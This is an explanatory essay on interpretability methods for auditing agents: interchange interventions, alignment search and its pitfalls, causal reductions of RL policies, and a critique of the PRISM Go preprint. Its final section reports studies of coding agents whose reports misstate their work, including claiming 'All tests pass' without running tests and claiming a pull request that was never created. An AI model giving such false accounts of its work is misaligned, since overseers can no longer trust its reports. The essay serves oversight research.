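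Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at L and then adds z. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The network normally outputs 6 for the base. If the hypothesis is right, replacing L's value in the base run with its value from the source run should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output is still 6, the later layers don't use L. If it is 15, L must also carry z.

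Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of n swaps in which the network does what the causal model predicts:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N^(L←sᵢ)(bᵢ) = C^(V←sᵢ)(bᵢ)].

Here N^(L←s)(b) is the network's output for b after the swap, and C^(V←s)(b) is the causal model's. The 2021 paper stated the equality inside the brackets, and later work by Geiger's group turned it into this score.

Many swaps shouldn't change the robot's action, and these inflate the score. Suppose 5% of the objects the robot handles are heavy and V is "heavy or light". Two randomly chosen objects have the same V 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If the robot normally acts as C predicts, even a location with no influence on its actions will score 90.5%. Geiger and colleagues therefore focused on pairs for which the causal model predicts a different output after the swap, and called these pairs impactful.

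In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words like "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT got 88% of the test cases right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The causal models first computed the relation between two matching phrases and then used it to compute the answer. For each relation, the researchers ran a million swaps among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap came out as predicted. They found sizeable groups in BERT for almost all the relations, but much smaller ones in the LSTM. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location examined in BERT, but swaps at only a few of these locations affected the answer in the predicted way.

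A swap can separate what is stored at L from what is stored elsewhere, but not two things stored together at L. Suppose a tester copies a saved state from a night when somebody was in the lit corridor into a run where the corridor is dark and empty. The robot detours, as the summary about people predicts. But the copied state probably contained the lights too, so either the person or the lights could explain the detour. A better source is one of the 20 logged cases with a person and no lights. The summary still predicts a detour, but the robot drives straight down the corridor.

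Two papers extend the basic operation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the saved state comes from a run that itself included a swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses swaps to train a network to have the structure of a chosen causal model. Applied to an agent, this method would train the agent to fit the summary rather than test whether the summary is already true.

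### Finding the right directions to swap

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so copying a few of them may move only part of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) first learns an invertible map A that gives the hidden state new coordinates, and swaps some of those. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the result as

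ĥ = A⁻¹((I − D) A(h_base) + D A(h_source)),

where D is a matrix that selects the coordinates assigned to V, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the later layers respond to their sum. The base state is (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. The source state is (5, 1), with a sum of 6. Replacing only the base state's sum with the source's gives (2, 4), which has a sum of 6 and still has a difference of −2. This transfers the sum exactly, even though neither neuron has the value it had in the source.

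DAS leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains the map A to pass the test, adjusting it until the outputs after swaps match the causal model's predictions as often as possible. This is reasonable if the map can only turn and stretch the coordinates, but a more flexible map could change them in many other ways.

### Removing a factor, and keeping nothing else

An overseer may want to know whether the robot would have acted differently without a factor, or whether the factor alone is enough to produce the action. The first is a test of necessity and the second a test of sufficiency. Let h be the robot's internal state in a situation, and X the part of it that supposedly carries the factor. To remove X, a tester replaces it with its value from an unrelated episode. To keep only X, the tester replaces everything else. Over n situations,

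necessity = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[π(hᵢ without X) ≠ aᵢ],

sufficiency = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[π(hᵢ with only X) = aᵢ],

where aᵢ is the action the robot takes when nobody interferes, and π stands for the rest of the policy.

A signal's necessity and sufficiency scores can differ completely. Suppose one robot detours if it detects a person or lights, and another detours only if it detects both. Both robots approach a lit corridor with a person in it, and both detour. If a tester removes the person signal from the first robot, it still detours because of the lights, so the signal isn't necessary. If the tester keeps only that signal, the robot also detours, so the signal is sufficient. In the second robot, the same signal is necessary but not sufficient. A tester who ran only removal tests would wrongly conclude that the first robot doesn't respond to people.

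Backups like this are a known problem for tests that remove one thing at a time. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Aaron Mueller showing that counterfactual tests can miss causes. Later layers can also compensate for a removed part, an effect researchers call self-repair. Removing parts in combination helps, but ten parts have 1,023 possible combinations, so testers usually have to choose which ones to try.

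A sufficiency test can also mislead if the agent has a default action. If the robot drives down the corridor 67% of the time whatever it registers, keeping only a useless signal will preserve roughly that share of its "corridor" choices, which may look like partial success. The baseline should be the result of keeping an unrelated part of the same size.

When a bottleneck policy has no second input, the whole code is sufficient by construction, but the code's name may not be. A tester can check the name by replacing the code with one that a reader would describe the same way, such as by changing a "phone" score from 0.97 to 0.93. If the action changes, the policy is using information the name leaves out.

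### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved that if A can be any invertible function, then under five assumptions there is a perfect match under interchange interventions between a network and any algorithm that solves the same task.

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text or digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
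- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

In the proof, no two inputs share a hidden state, so a complicated enough map can identify the input from the state. The map can then compute the algorithm's variable for that input, store it in one coordinate, and keep the rest of the information in the others. After a swap, the inverse map receives the variable from one input and the remaining information from another. It computes the algorithm's answer for that combination and outputs a hidden state that leads the network to the same answer. Every swap therefore succeeds, whether or not the network ever computed the variable.

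So in principle, some map always gives a perfect IIA, both for the true explanation of the robot's detours and for any false one that gives the same routes. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a kind of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anybody could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so they tried to learn one.

One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors agree, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised algorithm first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With a linear map, IIA for a trained three-layer network fell sharply in the last layer, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stores the two intermediate results there in a usable form. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

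They then fitted maps to untrained networks with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they can't solve the task. The most complex map still reached an IIA above 80%. This was the best of five attempts with different seeds, and the task has only two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time if both were equally common. Even so, an algorithm found in a random network did not come from training.

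The result was starker for language models, which were tested on sentences where one person gives something to another. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that to pick the answer. Non-linear maps achieved 100% IIA on Pythia models with random weights. They also gave good matches in the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

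Not every false explanation passed. In the vector task, an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map wasn't powerful enough, since the information seemed to be present in the network. A score can therefore be low because the map was too weak or high because it was too strong, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that networks don't always do that.

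### Three controls

These results suggest some precautions for anybody who wants to use IIA to check a summary of an agent.

Testers should repeat the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture and random weights. They should refit the map from scratch, with the same amount of data, to measure how well it can do when the network is untrained. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues included a weaker version of this control, a BERT model that had not been trained on the task.

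They should also restrict the map, usually to linear functions, and report how the score changes as they loosen the restriction. As the largest Pythia model in the experiments learned the name task, its linear score rose roughly in line with its performance, while its score with the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. The linear score is therefore more informative, but linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

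Finally, testers should score the map on interventions that were not used to fit it. A random split of the same data is too easy a test. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out examples, and random networks still did well. But when the test sentences used names that were not in the fitting data, the non-linear map had low IIA. For the cleaning robot, the equivalent would be testing in another building, or with new people and objects.

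An invented example shows how the controls can change a conclusion. A tester checks the summary "it detours when the corridor lights are on" using both kinds of map, on the trained robot and on a copy with random weights. The corrected score is calculated like the normalised simulatability gain, with the random copy as the baseline:

corrected IIA = (IIA_trained − IIA_random) / (1 − IIA_random).

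| Map | Where tested | Trained robot | Random copy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear | Same building | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Linear | Same building | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Non-linear | New building | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Linear | New building | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Without the controls, the tester would report the non-linear map's score of 0.96. But the map can get most of that score on an untrained robot, and little of the rest carries over to a new building. The linear map's score of 0.88 is lower but is much better evidence for the summary.

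The corrected score is a rough guide, not an estimate of how faithful the summary is. Scores for random networks vary from seed to seed, so it is better to average several. The corrected score is negative if the trained network matches the algorithm less well than the random one. If the random network scores 100%, as the random Pythia models did, the denominator is zero and the corrected score is undefined. In that case, no score from the trained network could count as evidence anyway.

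A random copy doesn't rule out a competing explanation either. Sutter and colleagues cite a study by Méloux and others in which several different algorithms matched the same network. The tester should therefore test the summary about people with the same procedure, using pairs on which the two summaries disagree.

### States the agent never reaches

Swapping part of a state can produce a combination that the network would never produce on its own. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example in which all natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r). That point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, moved hidden states away from their natural distribution.

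This is often harmless. If the later layers ignore a direction, a strange value along it doesn't affect them. In matrix form, if Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. But the strange state can be harmful if it activates a part of the network that is inactive in ordinary use, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They built a tiny network to show one. It classifies an input as A if any of its three units is active, although on natural inputs from class A, only the first or second unit is ever active. They then added the average difference between the classes to two B inputs, a standard way to turn B into A. Both inputs flipped to A, but one did so only because the third unit switched on, which never happens on natural inputs.

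Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, had already shown how swaps along a chosen direction can produce this kind of illusion. In their case, the chosen direction combines one that varies between inputs but doesn't affect the output with one that normally stays constant but would affect the output if it changed. In a simplified version, the robot's internal state contains two numbers. The first is 1 if somebody is in the corridor and −1 if not, and the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, though the robot would detour if it were 1.

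With the empty corridor, (−1, 0), as the base and the occupied one, (1, 0), as the source, swapping the first number doesn't change what the robot does, and swapping the second replaces 0 with 0. But if DAS picks the diagonal direction (1, 1), the two states differ by (1, 1) along it, so the swap turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the robot detours. It detours because the swap used the difference in the first number to push the second to a value it never otherwise has. The result can wrongly suggest that the tester has found where the robot stores the presence of people and shown that the robot acts on it.

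Makelov and colleagues propose checking for this by swapping only the component that the later layers can respond to. When they did so, the effect vanished, which they considered good reason to doubt the explanation. They expected such directions to exist in any multilayer-perceptron layer that sits between two parts of a network that pass a feature along.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply as arguing that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating swaps rather than a basic flaw in the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on one's definition of causation. Makelov and colleagues themselves allowed that explaining behaviour by whole components need not take precedence over explaining it by directions. For an overseer, though,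 the definition is fairly clear, because the overseer wants to know why the robot acted as it did on a real night, and a pathway that was inactive that night can't be the reason.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how often this happens in practice by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions and could check whether each successful one had depended on the pathways by switching them off.

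DAS was good at finding the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways when those pathways produced visibly abnormal activity in individual neurons. Discarding interventions that move the state too far from its natural values did not work as a safeguard in this task, because the successes that relied on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural states than the others.

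A better detector examines the intervention's effect on later neurons. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The best versions of this test worked well at picking out interventions that had succeeded by the wrong route when single neurons behaved abnormally, but were much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unnatural.

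In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure reached about 30% in a grammar task, though only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. These results give some support to both sides. An optimised search will exploit a hidden pathway if there is one, but ordinary models may have few that it can exploit. The low figures also exclude pathways that the detector misses.

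Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem with a penalty that pulls swapped states towards natural states with the same variable values. In a language model, adding a small amount of this penalty to the usual DAS objective brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. On an artificial task, they trained a map on a version of the penalty alone, and the distance between the distributions of swapped and natural states was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for a map trained in the usual way. IIA was nearly perfect for both. They caution that smaller deviations don't rule out hidden pathways. Testers can also avoid much of the risk by changing real inputs, such as the corridor lights, and checking whether the result agrees with the internal swap.

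### Learning a summary from perturbed actions

The methods so far test an existing summary, but Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use interventions to learn one in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They let a trained policy choose its action Aₜ at each step, add a small random shift δAₜ before the action takes effect, and record the total reward. They made the shifts about as large as they could without seriously harming performance, so that the policy would keep its main patterns of behaviour.

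The method, nonlinear targeted causal reduction, compresses each episode into two numbers, the total reward Y and a single "high-level cause" Z that should account for Y. Two maps connect the episode to this small model.

- τ summarises what happened. It computes Z from the states and actions, and Y from the rewards.
- ω summarises the intervention. It turns the whole list of shifts into one shift of Z.

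In the small model, Y = αZ + W, where α is the strength of the effect and W is random noise. There are two ways to predict what a list of shifts i will do. One can run episodes with those shifts and summarise them with τ, or one can move Z by ω(i) in the small model. A good summary gives the same distribution of Y and Z both ways. The interventional consistency loss measures how far it falls short:

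L_cons = E_i[D(P_τ^(i)(Y, Z) ‖ P_H^(ω(i))(Y, Z))].

P_τ^(i) is the distribution from the summarised episodes, and P_H^(ω(i)) is the distribution from the small model. D measures the difference between them, and E_i averages over the shifts. For example, if pushing a motor harder throughout an episode lowers the average reward by 10 and α is 2, ω should turn that list of shifts into −5.

A flexible τ could produce many different summaries that fit the data. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exactly consistent summary is unique, apart from its scale and starting point, under these assumptions:

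- Random noise and the shifts are simply added to the states and actions, and the noise in these is independent of the noise in the rewards.
- The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. A normal distribution meets this condition, but a uniform one does not.
- Z has some effect on Y, so α isn't zero.
- The summary is exact for every possible list of shifts, however large.

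Real experiments can't meet the last condition, because they use a finite number of mostly small shifts. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the shifts leave out part of the possible range, infinitely many summaries can make the loss zero. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an exact summary exists. They found a family of artificial systems for which it does, and the method recovered the known answer on ten of these. For a real robot, they can only hope that the summary is unique. They add a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to normal. In tests on artificial systems, the penalty helped most when the shifts were small compared with the noise.

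To keep the summary readable, the method builds τ from one curve for each variable at each time step. The resulting heat maps show which values, at which moments, go with high or low reward.

They first applied this to two policies for swinging up a pendulum and balancing it upright, with 100,000 lists of shifts and 100 episodes for each. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the policy has to build up momentum. The heat maps for the first policy showed that it earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical, so this difference was a flaw in the policy. Comparing average rewards from the two sides confirmed it. An earlier, linear version of the method did not reveal the flaw, because a straight line can't show that two groups of movements lead to different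 results.

The second policy often let the pendulum tip over from the top, then pushed it through a full turn to get it back up. Here ω showed that more torque in the negative direction would raise the reward, especially late in the episode, and recordings of the pendulum's position were consistent with this. The linear version also found this flaw.

The other experiment used a simulated robot arm with air-powered muscles that returned table tennis balls. Rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. Balls that went far towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net were harder for the robot. Kekić and colleagues compared this with where 400 missed balls had passed the racket. More had passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than the inner, which fits the heat maps.

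The method explains differences in reward, so it shows which behaviour matters for success but not why the policy produced it. An early swing loses points, but the policy may have swung the arm early because it estimated the ball's speed wrongly or because it reacted to the arm's position. Two policies that made the same movements for these different reasons would get the same heat maps.

The framework allows targets other than reward. Instead of disturbing the cleaning robot's actions, a tester could add small random errors to its readings of weight, colour and position, and set the target Y to how strongly the policy prefers the bin. The learned summary would then describe what affects the choice, at least among the readings the tester disturbed. Kekić and colleagues did not try this on their pendulum or robot arm, where the target was always reward.

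## A worked check: a Go-playing agent reduced to 64 codes

PRISM (Policy Reuse via Interpretable Strategy Mapping) combines several of these methods. It clusters an agent's internal states, makes a policy choose actions from the clusters alone, and then intervenes on the clusters to see what changes. A single author described it in a March 2026 preprint. The aim was to transfer skill from one agent to another without retraining, but the preprint also calls the clusters "causally validated concepts". An auditor would want to know which agent that claim is about.

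In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid and try to surround territory. The usual board is 19×19, but PRISM's agents played on a 7×7 board with 49 crossings. The author trained three agents with the same encoder design. PPO and DQN, named after their training algorithms, learned from reward, and BC learned by copying the moves of GnuGo, a free Go program. GnuGo was also the opponent in the tests.

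### From a trained agent to a table of codes

PRISM freezes a trained agent's encoder, groups its feature vectors into 64 clusters with k-means, and trains a new policy whose only input is the cluster number. If h is the feature vector for a board position and c(h) is its cluster, the original agent plays π(h) and the new policy plays ρ(c(h)). Both use the same encoder, but ρ contains none of the layers that turned features into moves in the original.

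A choice among 64 codes carries at most 6 bits. If ρ always makes the same move for a given code, the whole policy is a table with 64 rows, which would fit on a page. The table would be easy to read, but it might not describe the agent being studied.

### Overriding and removing codes

In 2,500 interventions, the author replaced the current code with another one, and the new policy's move changed in 69.4% of them.

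The design nearly guarantees a result like this, because the new policy's only input is the code. If the policy has one move per code, it is a table with 64 rows, and every intervention compares two of them. There are only 2,016 pairs of rows, so reading the table would have given the exact answer. The preprint's p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶ is about what a test against a rate of 50% would give, but nothing about Go makes 50% the right baseline.

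An arbitrary grouping could pass the same test. Suppose someone grouped positions by the number of stones on the board and trained a policy on the group numbers. Overriding the group number would often change that policy's move too, even if the original agent never counted stones.

The author also removed codes one at a time. Removing C16, which covers 15.4% of positions, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Removing C47, the most used code at 33.0%, lowered it by 9.4 points. Relative to how often each code occurs, removing C16 lowered the win rate about 11 times as much. An overseer who reviewed only the most common codes would have missed the one that mattered most for winning. But the drop in win rate also depends on what the policy does when the code is missing. If the replacement for C47 usually leads to the same move, removing C47 will look harmless however much the policy relies on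 it.

### An opponent that fixed play can beat

The BC agent's encoder gave every position the same code, so its new policy received no information about the board. The policy still won 98% of its games. In another comparison, one way of matching two agents' codes produced a policy that always played the same action and won 97.2% of its games. A random agent won 3.5%.

The author suggests that consistent play can exploit GnuGo on such a small board. Raising GnuGo's difficulty setting didn't make it harder for a random agent to beat, since the agent won equally often against levels 1, 5 and 10. An auditor should also ask how an agent can repeat one action for a whole game, because a player can't place a stone on an occupied intersection. The action might be to pass, or the software might replace illegal moves with legal ones. In the second case, the software's list of legal moves would give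 the policy information about the board that did not come through the 64 codes.

A policy that cannot tell any positions apart wins 97% or 98% of the time, so recognising C16 positions isn't necessary for beating GnuGo. The drop to 51.8% after removing C16 shows only that the 64-code policy plays badly without that code.

PRISM pairs the codes of two agents so that the second can use the first one's policy. Two of the six transfers succeeded, with win rates of 69.5% and 76.4%, compared with 9.2% when the codes were left unmatched. The pairing clearly made a difference, and the author is right that the weak opponent doesn't affect this comparison, because every policy faced it. But both successful transfers did worse than the fixed action, so their win rates are poor evidence that the codes capture strategy.

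Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found something similar in seven Atari games. They converted trained policies into finite-state machines, which move between a limited number of internal states, and looked for the points where the next state depended on the screen. At each point, they could remove every branch but one without lowering the score. In Pong, one agent picked among three routines based on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position. A version that always used the same routine still got the maximum score of 21.

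The ball's position was nevertheless a decision factor, because it determined which routine the agent used. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. A test that measures only wins will miss such factors. C47 might likewise determine a third of the new policy's moves while hardly affecting the result.

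### The missing comparison of moves

The preprint reports no measurable loss of performance from the bottleneck. This doesn't show that the original agent was using the 64 codes, because two policies can win equally often by playing different moves. For example, when the author varied the number of codes in shorter training runs, the new policy won most often with 8 codes and with 64. These are very different groupings, and the win rate doesn't show which of them, if either, the original agent uses.

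DQN's new policy won 64.1% of games, against 54.5% for the original. The author's explanation is that the original still made occasional random moves during testing, but nobody has checked this by switching those moves off. A faithful copy should also lose the games that the original loses.

Move-by-move agreement would be a better test, and the preprint's abstract, discussion and conclusion give no figure for it. The auditor would show both policies the same positions, taken from new games by the original agent, and count how often they choose the same move. The original agent's games alone are enough to calculate the highest agreement that any policy could reach using these codes:

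A_max = Σₖ p(k) maxₐ P(a | k),

where p(k) is the share of positions with code k, and P(a | k) is how often the original plays move a in those positions. Suppose the original plays its favourite move in only 40% of C47 positions. At least 60% of the moves in a third of all positions would then be wrong, so agreement could not exceed about 80%, however well the new policy was trained.

High agreement would show that the table of codes predicts the original agent's moves, which win rates can't show. The agent might still have other reasons for those moves. Low agreement would be more decisive, because a summary that gives a different move from the agent's can't contain everything that determined the agent's choice.

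### Different seeds, different codes

Running k-means with different seeds gave PRISM quite different codes. The preprint reports an adjusted Rand index of 0.214 and a normalised mutual information of 0.587 between runs.

The Rand index looks at pairs of positions. Two groupings agree about a pair if both put it in one cluster or both split it up, and the index RI is the share of pairs on which they agree. With 64 clusters, most pairs are split up in any grouping, so even two unrelated groupings with equal clusters agree on about 97% of pairs. The adjusted index corrects for this:

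ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI]),

where E[RI] is the agreement expected by chance. As Gates and Ahn (2017) explain in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, 1 means that the groupings are identical, 0 means that they are as similar as random ones, and a negative value means that they are less similar than that.

If all 64 codes were equally common, a score of 0.214 would mean that two positions with the same code in one run had about a 23% chance of sharing a code in another. But two of PRISM's codes, C47 and C16, cover nearly half of all positions, which would raise the chance to roughly a third or somewhat more. Even so, most pairs of positions that share a code in one run have different codes in another.

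The author puts more weight on the 0.587 and concludes that the runs find much the same structure with different boundaries. But normalised mutual information is usually above zero even for unrelated groupings, because mutual information can't be negative and chance fluctuations can only push it up, as Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) point out in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*. In *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection*, Lim (2024) assigned 1,024 objects to clusters at random and compared these clusters with a fixed grouping. The normalised score rose with the number of clusters, while the adjusted Rand index stayed near zero.

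How much this matters for PRISM depends on the number of positions compared. Two unrelated groupings into 64 equal clusters would score about 0.37 on 1,000 positions, but only about 0.05 on 10,000. So the runs probably share some structure, but 0.587 overstates it, perhaps by a lot. An auditor could find the right baseline by shuffling the codes from one run and recalculating the score.

Lim found that the adjusted Rand index can misjudge similarity when cluster sizes are very uneven, as they are in PRISM. Its usual correction for chance also assumes that random groupings have the same cluster sizes as the real ones, but Gates and Ahn note that repeated runs of k-means fix only the number of clusters. Neither score is reliable enough to establish how stable the codes are.

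The preprint also reports a stability of 0.999 when the author added small random errors to the features. This was within a single run, so it shows that most positions are not right on a boundary, but not that the boundaries would be in the same place in another run. The author suggests fixing the seed for practical use, which makes the codes repeatable but no more faithful. It would be more informative to cluster again with ten seeds and check whether each run has a code that covers roughly the same positions as C16 and is as harmful to remove.

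### Failure on Breakout

The same procedure failed in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. PPO's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, which is what a random agent gets, and DQN's fell from 9.8 to 0.5. The new policies had learned only how often the original agents used each action, regardless of what was on the screen.

The author says this is because the right action depends on where the ball is heading, and the clusters group frames that look alike even when the ball is moving in different directions. The author takes the contrast with Go as confirmation that Go positions fall into distinct strategic types. But fixed play beats GnuGo on a 7×7 board, so codes with no information about strategy could also have done well there. The contrast is consistent with both this simpler explanation and the author's.

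Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, had more success reducing Breakout agents to codes by placing the codes inside the original network. They trained one small network to compress the agent's memory into discrete codes and rebuild it from them, and another to do the same for its view of the screen. They inserted both into the agent, whose later layers then chose the action from the rebuilt versions. The score fell from 773 to between 25 and 85, but further training to match the original agent's action probabilities raised it to between 377 and 423.

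Part of the remaining loss came from one rare situation. After clearing the first board, the player has to press a button to continue, and the version with codes didn't press it. Clustering could also handle rare situations badly, because a rare position adds little to the total squared distance that k-means minimises.

In the later study by Danesh and colleagues, a Breakout machine with well over a thousand states scored 404, and it scored the same after a standard procedure merged those states into 8 or 11. But the game was deterministic, meaning that the same actions always had the same results, and a machine that ignored the screen also scored 404. The scores therefore don't show that a few codes can track a ball.

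### Verdicts and further tests

| Test | What it supports about the new policy | What it supports about the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding codes | It acts on the codes, as its design requires | Nothing |
| Removing codes | Losing C16 costs it far more games than losing C47 | Nothing |
| Win rates in Go | It can beat GnuGo on a small board | Very little, since fixed play also wins |
| Clustering again | Its codes are one grouping among many | Its features have some structure that recurs across runs |
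| Breakout | It can't play | The codes leave out something the agent needs |

To find out whether the codes are faithful to the original agent, the auditor would have to intervene on that agent. One test keeps only the information in the code by replacing the features of each position in a cluster with those of the real position closest to the cluster's centre. The auditor feeds these features into the original agent's later layers and counts how often it still chooses the move it would have made. Using real features avoids giving the network an average state that it never reaches in play. The scores Koul and colleagues report before further training are evidence of this kind, because the agent's layers had not yet adapted to the codes.

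Another test changes the code while keeping the rest of h the same. The auditor replaces h with h + μ_d − μ_c, where μ_c is the centre of the current cluster and μ_d is the centre of another. If the codes are faithful, the agent should switch to a move it typically makes in cluster d. The replacement can produce unnatural states, so the result needs the same controls as any other internal swap, including a comparison with clusters from an untrained encoder.

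Both tests should use several k-means seeds and positions from games against an opponent that fixed play can't beat. If the original agent's moves usually stayed the same after the first change and changed with the code in the second, and both results held across seeds, the 64 codes would be a good account of how it plays. If its moves varied as much within a code as between codes, the table would describe only the policy that PRISM built from it.

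## Plans and reports that agents write about their own work

PRISM had to build its description of a Go-playing network from outside, because the network can't explain its moves. Agents based on language models write their own descriptions, including a plan beforehand, notes along the way and a report at the end. A cleaning robot of this kind might plan to empty the bins, sort the desks and mop the kitchen, and in the morning report "All desks sorted, nothing valuable thrown away".

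An overseer can ask how much of the robot's work a plan or report covers, and whether it is accurate. The overseer can also ask whether the text played a causal role, meaning whether the robot would have acted differently if the text had been different. A morning report can't have influenced the night's work, even if it covers all of it. A plan might determine which rooms the robot visits but leave out everything it does there.

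### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measured coverage in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compared the agents' stated plans, their final messages to users, and the logs of their 355,942 tool calls. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The surrounding software records the log, so the agent doesn't control what it includes.

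Omission is the share of logged actions that the report doesn't refer to. If L is the log and R is the list of claims in the report,

Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in R matches a}| / |L|.

The average over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, which means that a report referred to about one action in eleven. Recoverability is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. The paper compared this list with the log using an F1 score,

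F1 = 2m / (p + q),

where p is the number of actions on the list, q is the number in the log, and m is how many of them can be paired off by type. The average was 0.202.

These figures sound alarming largely because of the scoring. A claim can match at most one action, so "edited twelve files" matches only one. The median report had four claims and the median log had 59 actions. At those lengths, a report with four true claims still has an omission of at least 55/59, or 0.93. Someone who inferred one action from each claim, and got all four right, would have an F1 of 8/63, or 0.13, close to the median recoverability of 0.14. The paper acknowledges that reports have to be shorter than logs. In a different analysis, it avoids a similar ratio because that ratio could not exceed about 0.13 at these lengths, but recoverability has nearly the same problem.

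So the two measures mostly show that reports are short. They treat all actions alike, but an overseer would mind if a report left out one deletion and wouldn't mind if it left out 50 file searches. Omission was also a poor warning sign that the developer would later change or remove the agent's code, since the omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

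### Whether the claims are true

A short report can still be accurate, and the paper also tried to measure accuracy. Simple rules handled many of the claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the others against the log. One of the researchers judged 99 of the model's cases without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 56% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims, and the researcher accepted 36%.

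The paper therefore drew no conclusions from its estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. It treats the figure as a lower bound because the model erred in the agents' favour. The same model also helped match claims to actions for the omission measure, where its leniency could only make the reports look more complete than they were.

The hand-checked cases are more informative than the failed estimate. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code), but its log contained no command that would have created one. About a third of all claims described outcomes like these rather than actions. To check an outcome, a reader needs to find the action that established it. For the claim "nothing valuable thrown away", that action might be the robot looking through the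 bins. An agent's internal states may also reveal a false claim of completion, but it is much easier to notice that a log entry is missing.

### Whether reports drift back to the plan

On average, the agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps. To study how this affected the reports, the paper turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types. LCS(X, Y) is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both X and Y in the same order, allowing gaps. Divergence measures how far the log departs from the plan P:

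Div = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|.

If the robot planned to read, write and run, but its log shows read, read and run, the LCS is 2 and the divergence is 1/3. A second measure, called repair, compares the report's fit to the plan with its fit to the log:

Rep = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|.

Repair was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and its median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair rose steeply as agents diverged from their plans. The fitted difference in repair between an agent that followed its plan completely and one that abandoned it completely was 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper concludes that reports move closer to the plan as the work departs from it.

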